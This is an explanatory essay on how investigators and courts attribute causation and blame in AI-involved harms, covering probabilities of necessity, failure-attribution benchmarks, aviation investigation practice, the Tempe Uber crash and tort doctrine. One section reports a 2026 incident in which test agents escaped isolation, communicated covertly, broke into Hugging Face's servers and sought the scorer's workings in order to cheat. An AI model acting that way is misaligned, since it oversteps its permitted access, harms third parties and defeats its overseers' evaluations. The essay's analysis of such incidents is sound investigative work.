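The best evidence is often what the same people did on other days. The hospital's order history may show how often its nurses changed the model's figures, and what doses they entered when the model was down for maintenance. If this nurse entered the model's figure unchanged in 398 of her last 400 orders, she would almost certainly have entered the right dose if the model had suggested it. Her orders from before the hospital bought the model are a better guide to what she would have done with no suggestion at all. The investigator can also give other nurses the same chart with different suggestions, though people may take more care when they know it is a test.

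The nurse's own account deserves less weight because she now knows the dose was wrong and may want to protect her job. Even if she sincerely believes she would have caught the error, she may be mistaken, so the investigator has reason to look at her past orders before interviewing her.

Such estimates are fairly reliable for routine acts and poor for unusual ones. A nurse enters thousands of doses, but a person who mixed two cleaning products on a chatbot's advice had probably never done it before. Records of other users can show how many people searched the web after a refusal, but they reveal much less about what this user would have done.

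### From two rates to a probability

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined two quantities that measure necessity and sufficiency on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability of necessity (PN), from the overdose case, is the chance that a harm that followed the output would not have occurred without it. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the chance that the output would have caused the harm in a case where neither occurred. Both concern what would have happened if the output had been present instead of absent, or the reverse, so no experiment measures either directly. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a reissue of a 2000 paper, worked out what data can establish about them.

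Two assumptions make it possible to calculate both from the two rates of harm. The first is *exogeneity*, which here means that whether the output was present did not depend on other causes of the harm. An investigator who inserts the summary satisfies it. Ordinary business records may not, because the first agent might garble angry emails most often, and angry emails might also make the second agent quicker to close accounts. The second assumption is *monotonicity*, which means that the output never prevents the harm. If both hold,

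PN = (0.30 − 0.06) / 0.30 = 0.80

PS = (0.30 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06) ≈ 0.26.

The wrong summary was thus probably necessary for the loss but would usually not have been sufficient for it.

Monotonicity is the less secure of the two assumptions, because a "close the account" summary might occasionally save the pictures, for instance by leading the second agent to make a backup first. To see what difference this makes, imagine 100 occasions with chance fixed in advance, so that each summary would have a definite result on each one. At the two rates, the pictures would be lost on 30 occasions with the wrong summary and on 6 with the correct one, but these two sets of losses could overlap in more than one way.

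| When are the photographs lost? | The wrong summary never prevents a loss | It prevents as many as the rates allow |
|---|---|---|
| With either summary | 6 | 0 |
| Only with the wrong summary | 24 | 30 |
| Only with the correct summary | 0 | 6 |
| With neither | 70 | 64 |
| **PN** | 24/30 = 0.80 | 30/30 = 1 |
| **PS** | 24/94 ≈ 0.26 | 30/94 ≈ 0.32 |

Without monotonicity, PN could be anywhere from 0.80 to 1. Dropping the assumption can't lower PN, because any losses the wrong summary prevented must be offset by additional losses it caused. The investigator can therefore report "at least 0.80" without settling whether the wrong summary ever prevents a loss.

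Civil cases ordinarily require a claim to be more likely than not, which corresponds to a PN above one half. Under exogeneity, PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the *relative risk*, the rate of harm with the output divided by the rate without it. A relative risk above 2 therefore guarantees a PN above one half, and here it is 5. Courts have often used a doubling of risk as their threshold, which Tian and Pearl consider conservative. A smaller increase does not show that the output was probably unnecessary. If losses rose from 30% to 45%, PN could be anywhere from one third to 1 unless monotonicity held, which would fix it at one third.

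All these figures are uncertain because the run results are. With 100 runs of each kind, the usual 95% interval for the relative risk goes from about 2.2 to 11.5, which gives a range of 0.54 to 0.91 for the lower limit on PN. The low end of that range is still above one half, but only slightly.

Suppose that a clerk must approve each of the agent's deletions, and approves nine in ten without looking at the summary. Losses fall to 27% with the wrong summary and 5.4% with the correct one, but the ratio is the same, so PN is still 0.80. Now suppose that the clerk reads the summary and approves nine in ten deletions when it supports them, but only one in ten when it does not. Losses are then 27% with the wrong summary and 0.6% with the correct one, and PN rises to about 0.98. The clerk's check would have caught nearly all the agent's other mistakes but not this one, because the clerk relied on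 the same faulty summary. An investigator should therefore find out whether the person approving the agent's actions treats good and bad outputs differently, which is more informative than how often that person approves.

The probability of necessity (PN) is more useful in a lawsuit than the probability of sufficiency (PS). Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, notes that law is concerned with whether an act caused a harm that has already occurred, while much of statistics is concerned with predicting how likely a type of act is to cause a type of harm. A firm deciding whether to connect the same two agents in another office should care more about PS. However, PN measures only but-for necessity, so it can be low for an output that is a cause under the NESS test.

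### How well does automated attribution work?

Long logs take people a long time to read, so researchers have tried having language models read them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a test called Who&When from 184 failures by 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each failure, the model had to name the agent responsible and the *decisive error*, a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps met this but-for test, the researchers counted only the earliest, so the answer key may include one necessary condition and leave out others.

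Three experts made the answer key by reading the logs, without re-running anything. This took 84 hours, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated method for finding the agent that made the decisive error was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right only 14.2%. One method, which gave the model the whole log at once, did worse than random guessing at finding the step in automatically generated systems. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero. The methods did better at totals, and in the one hand-built system they all agreed with the experts about which agent made the most decisive errors. A developer can use that to decide what to repair first, but it does not show who caused a particular loss.

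Newer models are better at this but still unreliable. In *ReCast* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna picked the correct step between 16% and 32% of the time, depending on the test, when it went through the logs step by step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a more accurate method for Who&When, but finds that every method is much worse at naming the step than at naming the agent.

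Even a good score may not show that a method can identify what caused a failure. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), replay can confirm a decisive step for only 11.1% of the failures in τ-bench, a widely used test of agents. Across the study's benchmarks, the figure ranged from 0% to 87.4%. Where few failures have a decisive step, the answer key usually marks the point at which the agent gave up, and a rule that always picks the last step scores very well. In one set of logs described in *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), researchers had planted errors, and no written reasoning followed the planted error. Picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time, without any analysis of what went wrong.

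Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the logs of 62 failures, asked each model for one replacement action, and tested that action by replay instead of checking it against an answer key. The best model, xAI's Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. A successful repair is much stronger evidence than agreement with a label, but it shows only that the failure was still avoidable at that point. The earliest cause may lie elsewhere, since making an agent open a document it had skipped may rescue a run that went wrong much earlier.

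Du and Chen combined replay with their signed records in Audita. In one experiment, a group of agents solved school mathematics problems. One agent planned, three worked out answers, one combined them and one checked the result. Du and Chen measured each method's error as the distance between its division of responsibility and the correct one, so a perfect score was zero. A language model that read the logs had an error of 0.589, against 0.159 for the version of Audita meant for practical use. The comparison favours Audita, because the researchers' standard lets several agents share responsibility and takes their duties into account, while the language model could name only one agent. But the standard suits these failures, since between 95% and 98% of them had joint causes.

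In 300 simulated accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita correctly identified no culprit. The language models identified one every time, although their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". This is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on a model to read logs.

Du and Chen also tested whether an agent that writes more attracts more blame. They flooded the logs with an innocent agent's commands, none of which affected the outcome. No method blamed that agent more than before, including the language models that only read the logs. The test does not show whether an agent that writes a lot attracts too much blame when some of its output does affect the outcome.

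Audita's advantage disappeared when it could not re-run anything. On Who&When, whose logs cannot be replayed, a reduced version identified the correct agent 40.8% of the time, while language models reading the same logs scored between 41% and 51%. All of Du and Chen's evidence comes from simulations or small test systems, but it suggests that an investigator with limited time should prioritize preserving a system that can be re-run over finding a better way to read transcripts.

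### Long conversations, lost models and single cases

Some harms build up over months. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot every day from January to April and then has a breakdown. An investigator can re-run any one of the chatbot's replies, but the man's next message responded to the reply he actually got. If the investigator replaces a reply from January, the rest of the transcript no longer fits. Another model could simulate the man, but the result would depend on how well it imitated him, which nobody can check. Du and Chen exclude cumulative harms with no definite moment of occurrence. An investigator may do better to ask a narrower question, such as whether a different reply on the last evening would have led the man to call his sister. That question is still hard, but past evenings may offer some evidence.

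Developers also withdraw models, often before a dispute reaches court. Tian and Pearl's method requires the process that produces the outcomes to be the same in the test as in the incident, so runs of a successor model are weak evidence about its predecessor. Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators secure access to the model version involved in the incident, in the same software environment.

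An investigator can still test whether the wrong summary was necessary for the deletion if the first agent's model has been lost. The test requires the text of the summary and a working copy of the second agent. It doesn't require the first agent, because the investigator inserts the summary by hand. The investigator would need to run the first agent again only to find out why it wrote that summary.

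The hardest problem is moving from a group to a single case. Suppose that the rates of 30% and 6% had come from many different customers instead of re-runs of one customer's case, and that half the accounts were dormant. The wrong summary might raise losses from 0% to 36% among dormant accounts and from 12% to 24% among active ones. The averages are still 6% and 30%, but PN is 1 for a dormant account and could be as low as 0.50 for an active one, which does not meet a "more likely than not" standard. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows how such information can narrow the range for PN. It is worth collecting, but any case has features that nobody recorded.

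An investigator can also learn from how someone came to use a product. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with a lawsuit whose facts and figures they invented, in which a Mr. A died after choosing to take a drug. In an experiment that assigned the drug at random, 16 in 1,000 people died with it and 14 in 1,000 without it. Those two rates alone would give a PN of only 0.125. Outside the experiment, however, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who did not. If none of these 2,000 people had taken the drug, the experiment's death rate without it predicts 28 deaths, and 28 had already occurred among those who avoided it. So none of the people who chose the drug would have died without it, and PN is 1. The same reasoning applies to chatbots, since people who choose to ask one for medical advice may differ from volunteers whom a researcher tells to ask.

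Even a well-founded PN of 0.80 does not identify the cases in which the output was necessary. Of 30 lost albums, about 24 would have survived with a correct summary, and the customer's may or may not be among them. The log of the actual run sometimes helps. The evidence that the summary was necessary is stronger if the second agent gave it as the reason for deleting the account in its reasoning trace, and weaker if the agent cited an unpaid bill instead. But as Ezell and colleagues warn, a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced its action, so an investigator should also test the effect of the unpaid bill by removing it from the record and running the agent again.

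## Should investigators assign shares of blame at all?

Once an investigator has shown that the model's suggestion, the nurse's entry and the disabled check were all necessary for the overdose, the hospital, the developer and the patient's family will want to know who was most to blame. Aviation investigators decline to answer that question. SKYbrary's *Introduction to Accident Investigation* (2023) explains that under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, an investigation's sole objective is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The annex does allow proceedings to apportion blame, but they must be separate from the investigation, a requirement restated by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2015), the UN agency that issues the annex.

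The rule exists mainly because investigators need pilots to talk, and a pilot who expects a prosecutor to use the report against her has a reason to keep quiet. Also, as the electric light example showed, conditions that were all necessary cannot logically be divided into shares of a fixed whole. Courts do assign percentages of fault, but mainly by comparing people's conduct with a standard.

### What counts as a contributing factor

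The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reports *contributing factors* instead of causes. ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* defines a contributing factor as an event or condition that increases risk and without which, probably,

- the accident would not have happened,
- its consequences would not have happened or would have been less serious, or
- another contributing factor would not have occurred or existed.

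This is a but-for test with a stated level of confidence. "Probably" means a likelihood of about two thirds or more, which is stricter than a civil court's "more likely than not". But the last item on the list loosens the test for remote factors, because it lets the investigator work backwards one link at a time.

Suppose the hospital had no rule requiring staff to report a disabled check. The investigator thinks it 70% likely that such a rule would have got the check switched back on, and 70% likely that a working check would have stopped this order. Each link passes, so the missing rule is a contributing factor. Yet the chance that the rule would have prevented the injury is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is too low for a civil court. ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) accepts that remote factors will have a weaker connection to the accident, but prefers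 this link-by-link method because it finds more problems that someone can fix. A contributing factor is therefore not always a legal cause. Australian law bars the use of the bureau's reports in civil and criminal proceedings.

The ATSB's test also shares a weakness with the but-for test, since neither Ana's entry of the wrong dose nor Ben's would pass it. The bureau has a second category, "other factor that increased risk", where an investigator could record the habit of entering the model's figures unread. Annex 13's definition, which Law Insider's *contributing factors definition* reproduces, is broader and covers anything whose absence would have reduced the probability of the accident. Ana's entry qualifies if we judge that probability before knowing what Ben did.

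### Why not name the main cause?

The ATSB does not rank contributing factors, and it uses a runway accident in Bangkok to explain why. A Boeing 747 ran off the end of the runway after its captain cancelled a decision to abandon the landing. Critics of the bureau's report called the cancellation the most critical event and complained that the bureau had written too little about it. The bureau replied that the cancellation was one of five crew actions, and that if any one of them had not occurred, the accident, or another factor directly behind it, would probably not have happened. The cancellation was the most unusual of the five, but it offered the fewest lessons because the bureau found no evidence of what led the captain to do it. The bureau traced the other four actions to conditions and company practices that could have contributed to future accidents, so most of the report was about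 those.

Ranking also invites lobbying. A rule that ranks the factor closest to the accident first will usually select something a pilot or a nurse did, while one that favours the factor highest in the organisation will usually select a management decision. A party with money or reputation at stake will argue for whichever rule puts the blame on someone else. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), whose members are often closest to the accident, wants to drop even the word "cause". IFALPA's *Removal of causes in final reports* argues that the word oversimplifies accidents and that readers confuse it with liability.

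In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that the "root cause" is often just the place where the investigator stopped, since anyone tracing events backwards can always go one step further. Investigators tend to stop at something familiar or something they know how to fix. Leveson also points out that an accident can happen when every component works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in 1999 because its software mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut down the engines. The legs and the software both met their specifications, and the fault lay in how they interacted. She thinks investigators should ask why the controls on the whole system failed to prevent the loss, and that assigning blame makes that harder to find out.

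Leveson's point about stopping is sound, but every investigation has to stop somewhere. The ATSB generally stops when it reaches a problem that no organisation could reasonably be expected to fix. That rule is still a choice, but it is based on preventing accidents, not on who looks guilty.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also says it does not determine fault, yet it names a "probable cause" and lists contributing factors separately. Its best-known investigation of an automated car shows what can result from separating them. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

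According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle, switching several times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

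The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed its response for one second, because Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. By then, the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

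The software's error was almost certainly necessary for her death. The car was more than 100 metres away when the software first detected her. If the software had made a correct prediction at that point, the car could have stopped in about 40 metres, by a rough calculation, within the software's own braking limits.

Other conditions also pass the but-for test, or probably do. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking active, using 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the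 other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but the simulated effect was large.

The Board and the prosecutors treated these conditions very differently.

| Condition | Place in the Board's conclusions | Criminal charge |
|---|---|---|
| The operator was watching her phone | Probable cause | Operator charged |
| Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised operators poorly and did too little about their overreliance on automation | Contributing factors | None |
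| The pedestrian, impaired by drugs, crossed away from a crosswalk | Contributing factor | None |
| Arizona's transport department oversaw testing too loosely | Contributing factor | None |
| The software misjudged the pedestrian | Discussed in the findings, on neither list | None |
| Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking | Discussed in the findings, on neither list | None |

In 2019, a county attorney concluded that Uber was not criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

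The software's mistakes are missing from both of the Board's lists because the Board expected an experimental system to fail and reasoned that the danger depended on the safeguards around it. In Mackie's terms, the Board treated the errors as part of the causal field. This makes sense for deciding how to test cars safely, but a reader who took the two lists as complete would not learn that the software had made an error.

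The division between the lists is harder to defend. The Board described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. She had completed the same route in automated mode 73 times. Uber had removed the second person from its test cars and rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. The "probable cause" was therefore partly a result of the contributing factors. Visual Expert, a consultancy, found the division highly surprising for this reason.

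News organisations read the division as a verdict but disagreed about who was at fault. AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash* blamed the operator, while METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) blamed the company. The Board had said it was not assigning fault, but it made such headlines likely by singling out one person's failure as the probable cause. An unranked list of causes would probably have misled fewer people.

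American law bars litigants from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from the accident. The Board's regulations do allow them to use its investigators' factual reports, so a jury can learn when the software detected the woman without learning what the Board called the probable cause. The ban does not mention prosecutions.

### Investigating AI incidents without assigning blame

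No body like the NTSB investigates AI incidents in general, so most of the evidence comes from news reports. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, had collected more than 1,200 incidents by late 2025. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) derived six mechanisms of harm from an earlier review of more than 200 of these incidents. Hoffmann then checked the six mechanisms against 200 incidents chosen at random.

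| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| Misuse | A user turns the system to harm against the developer's intentions | Hateful recordings in cloned celebrity voices |
| Attack | An attacker exploits a weakness in the system | Prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards |
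| AI failure | The system makes an error, breaks down or gives biased results | An Arkansas program that miscalculated disabled people's hours of home care |
| Failure of human oversight | People who should catch a bad output do not | Reviewers who accepted a voice-recognition system's accusations of cheating |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does harm in its setting | A shopping site's search ranking that promoted vaccine misinformation |

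The reviewers in the cheating case worked for a company that ran English tests for people who needed British visas. Its software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, which should have alerted anyone to a problem. Two reviewers had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, yet they agreed to invalidate more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. Most of this harm required both the software's errors and the reviewers' acceptance of them, and Hoffmann notes that several mechanisms can operate at once. The dose case likewise involves failures of both the AI and human oversight.

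The mechanisms help investigators decide what to repair, since better testing does little about careless reviewers, but they do not measure anyone's share of the blame for an incident. Classifying an incident still involves some judgement about blame, because the first three mechanisms depend on who intended harm. Hoffmann acknowledges that outsiders often cannot tell, and treats doubtful cases as unintentional. Counts of the mechanisms may also understate integration harm, because it is rarely striking and journalists favour striking incidents.

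An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows what a closer investigation can achieve. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into a program using a specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and gained access to its servers and private data. They appear to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

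OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked through about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and nearly all of the agents' messages. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warn that it made mistakes, might have misled them deliberately, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

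The researchers had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and the part played by the benchmark. They name several conditions that led to the attack:

- Between 30% and 40% of the benchmark's target programs could not be broken into in the required way, by its makers' estimate. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.
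- OpenAI launched a very large number of agents at once and gave some of them enough computing budget to run for days.
- The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. They were wrong, but the belief led them to seek more information about the scorer.

These are plausible contributing factors, but nobody has tested them by re-running the incident with one changed. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so the researchers could not see whether it would have behaved differently if its tasks had been solvable.

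None of the seven questions concerned who was responsible, and the researchers' main conclusions do not assign responsibility. More importantly, the agreement excluded some facts needed to judge responsibility: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and the company's plans to prevent a recurrence. To test hacking ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues judge it likely that the filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but assessing this was outside their remit. Their timeline also shows that the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some tests, made changes and approved a restart on 7 July, and the attack began within days. An air accident investigator would want to know who approved the restart and what they knew.

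METR had proposed a wider inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned repairs would work. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### The case for blame

Critics of blameless investigation worry that it lets institutions escape responsibility, because a list of contributing factors can make a broken promise and bad luck look like the same sort of thing. Findings of blame are also useful to people outside the investigation. A hospital choosing between two models would like to know whether a developer's earlier accident came from an unforeseeable error or a skipped test. Even James Reason, the psychologist whose model of accidents the ATSB adapted, thought that organisations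 should not rule out blame entirely, because a small proportion of acts deserve punishment.

Accusations can also bring out facts. Hoffmann recounts that people in Arkansas complained for a long time about the program that cut their home care, but the state agency and the software's vendor found the error only when a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. The error had affected more than 19% of the people in the scheme.

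In the Tempe case, the investigation that disclaimed blame described Uber's failures in detail, while the criminal process, which exists to assign blame, ended with only the operator convicted. Prosecutors look for a person whose conduct was bad enough to punish, and they often have trouble finding one when many people in a company each did a little wrong. An institution can escape accountability under either approach, and the most important thing is that someone establishes what it did.

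The usual reply to the critics is that a separate body can decide fault from the same facts, as Annex 13 envisages. Australia did this after an airliner crashed near Lockhart River, Queensland, in 2005. The ATSB published its findings without ranking them, and a coroner then held an inquest. Lawyers for the aviation regulator argued that the bureau's method was biased towards finding fault with organisations. According to Flight Safety Foundation (2008), the coroner rejected this charge but questioned the bureau's fixed 66% threshold. He held the captain primarily responsible, which the bureau had declined to do, but also examined outside influences on the captain's behaviour.

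Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reach a similar view after studying nine industries. Systems that serve both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals usually require opposite designs. A firm will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. Wei and Heim attribute some of the NTSB's success in winning cooperation to its lack of regulatory power. They suggest that AI may need several reporting systems, each with one purpose.

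The reply depends on the second body being able to get the facts. In the Tempe case, the Board released more than 400 pages of documents before it voted on the probable cause (Insurance Journal, 2019). In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose which dates were in scope, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, beyond what they disclose, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that, while drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted a neutral party to have "NTSB-level access", with legislation to compel it if companies refuse.

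The researchers' concern is reasonable, since OpenAI could have kept everyone out. It is also a good argument for the commenter's proposal, because an investigator with a legal right of access does not need to be invited back. Without that right, any body that wants to decide fault has to gather much of the evidence again, starting with the safeguards that the researchers agreed not to assess.

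## When is a necessary contribution enough for liability?

Under tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm, an injured person ordinarily has to show that a wrong was necessary for the harm, but never that it was sufficient. Necessity is only one of the five elements of a claim for negligence, or carelessness, and the patient in the first dose case would have to prove all five against anyone she sued. The answers below assume that the developer skipped a standard test that would have exposed the error.

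| Element | Claim against the developer | Claim against the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| *Duty*: did the defendant have to take care to protect her? | Probably, since the firm sold the model for use on patients | Yes, as with any patient |
| *Breach*: was the defendant careless? | Yes, because a careful firm would have run the test | Yes, because staff left the check off for a week |
| *Factual cause*: would care have prevented the injury? | Yes, if the firm would have corrected the error | Yes, because a working check would have stopped the order |
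| *Scope of liability*: is this the kind of harm that made the conduct careless? | Yes, because overdoses are the reason to test a dosing model | Yes, because the check exists to stop overdoses |
| *Damage*: did she suffer a harm that the law compensates? | Yes | Yes |

With slightly different facts, one element can fail while the others hold. The duty is less clear when a general-purpose chatbot answers a stranger's question about medicine, because courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for mistaken information. Scope of liability excludes coincidences. Suppose the overdose did no lasting damage but kept the patient in hospital for another night, and part of the ceiling fell on her that night. The model's suggestion was necessary for her head injury, but a falling ceiling is not one of the risks that testing a dosing model is meant to reduce. And if the patient is one of the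 70 in 100 whom a tenfold dose does not hurt, she has no claim for negligence, even if everyone involved was careless.

In a product liability claim, the patient has to prove that the product was defective, not that the developer was careless, so the developer may have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. The patient still has to show that the defect was necessary for her injury.

### Careful conduct, not a world without AI

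A court applying the but-for test asks whether the harm would have occurred if the defendant had taken care, or if the product had not had the defect. Wright explains that courts look at the wrongful aspect of the conduct, such as a driver's excess speed, and not at the conduct as a whole, such as driving. If a child runs into the road so suddenly that a speeding driver would have hit her just as hard at the legal speed, the driving was necessary for her injury but the speeding was not. A couple of American cases about missing product warnings did look at the whole conduct, but Wright considers them idiosyncratic.

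This choice can decide a case about AI. In each version of the dose case below, the model suggests 50 milligrams instead of 5, the nurse enters 50, and the patient is injured.

| What else is true | With no model | With a model that suggests 5 milligrams | Was the error necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse would otherwise have phoned the doctor, who would have said 5 | Unharmed | Unharmed | Yes |
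| The nurse would otherwise have misread the chart and entered 50 herself | Injured | Unharmed | Yes |
| The patient has an unrecorded allergy, so 5 milligrams would have hurt her just as badly, but the doctor knows of it and would have chosen another drug | Unharmed | Injured | No |

In the second version, the patient would have fared no better without AI, but that does not give the developer a defence to a claim that the model should have worked. In the third, the output was necessary for the injury, but the mistake in it was not. The patient would have avoided the injury if the hospital had never bought the model, but would have had the same reaction if the model had been faultless.

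The answers change if the patient argues that the developer should never have sold the model, because the comparison is then with what would have happened without it. Her claim fails in the second version, because the nurse would have made the same mistake. In the third version, it passes the but-for test but probably fails on scope of liability, because the sale was careless due to the risk of wrong doses, and she would have reacted to the correct dose too.

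The patient's lawyer therefore has to choose carefully which precaution to accuse the developer of omitting. Arguing that the model should have displayed a reminder to check every dose would be weak, because this nurse almost never changed the model's figures and would probably have ignored a reminder. A better argument is that the developer should have run the test that would have exposed the error. If no reasonable test would have exposed it, the patient can still bring a product liability claim, because a model without the error would have suggested the right dose.

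### The but-for test, "substantial factor" and Burrage

American courts differ about when a cause has to be necessary. Many follow the Restatements published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* adopts the but-for test but makes an exception for harms with more than one sufficient cause, such as the two fires in Wisconsin.

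The first two Restatements asked instead whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Wright traces this phrase to the legal scholar Jeremiah Smith, who proposed it in 1911 and 1912 mainly to limit how far liability extends. Smith still required conduct to pass the but-for test, except when there were two sufficient causes. Many judges later used the phrase to decide whether conduct was a cause at all. Dan Dobbs, the author of a treatise on torts, called it "not so much a test as an incantation". Wright quotes him and considers the phrase useless for either purpose.

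California still uses the phrase because of *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case in which jurors may have misunderstood the but-for test. A twelve-year-old boy who could not swim drowned on an outing to a lake with a friend's family. The jury found that the friend's parents had been negligent but that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death. According to Wright, their negligence was plainly necessary for the drowning. The defence lawyer had twisted the but-for test to argue that the parents were not liable if the boy's inability to swim was also necessary. This is the plea of insufficiency from the dose case, and here the jury apparently accepted it.

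The California Supreme Court told trial judges to stop using the "proximate cause" instruction, partly because almost a quarter of the participants in an experiment misread the phrase, some of them as "approximate cause". The replacement instruction defined a "legal cause" as a substantial factor in bringing about the injury. Wright points out that a quarter of the participants in the same experiment thought a legal cause was the opposite of an illegal one.

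California's current standard jury instruction drops "legal cause" and describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. In ordinary cases, the judge adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. This brings back the but-for test, so the California instruction and the *Restatement (Third)* usually give the same result. The results can differ when a cause was necessary but looks small. A developer could tell a California jury that one line of text was trivial compared with a nurse who did not read it and a hospital that had switched off its safety check. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, the size of the contribution would not affect whether the suggestion was a factual cause.

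The US Supreme Court rejected a looser standard in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. A federal statute set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the use of the drug sold. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to Banka's death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough. The Supreme Court held instead that, at least when the drug was not sufficient by itself to kill, prosecutors had to prove that it was necessary for the death.

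The Court did not require the heroin to be the only cause, or even the main one. In its example, a man weakened by several diseases takes poison. The poison causes his death if he would have survived without it, even though the diseases also played a part. *Burrage* concerned a criminal statute, so civil courts may accept less. But if an expert can testify only that a chatbot's answer "contributed" to a death, that testimony doesn't show that the person would have survived without the answer, which is the same gap the two experts left in *Burrage*.

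| Kind of cause | *Restatement (Third)* | California | *Burrage* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary but minor | A cause | A cause unless remote or trivial | A cause |
| Sufficient by itself, with another sufficient cause present (Ana's order and Ben's) | A cause | A cause | Left open |
| One of ten polluters, when any six would have done the same damage | A cause | A cause unless remote or trivial | Not a cause |

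### How sure does a court have to be?

In American and English civil cases, the claimant has to show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Many courts in continental Europe also demand a high degree of probability in civil cases, and German judges generally have to be personally convinced that a fact is true. In the case of the deleted photographs, re-runs gave a probability of necessity of at least 0.80. With that evidence, the customer might win a civil case in England but lose one in Germany, and it would not be enough for a criminal conviction.

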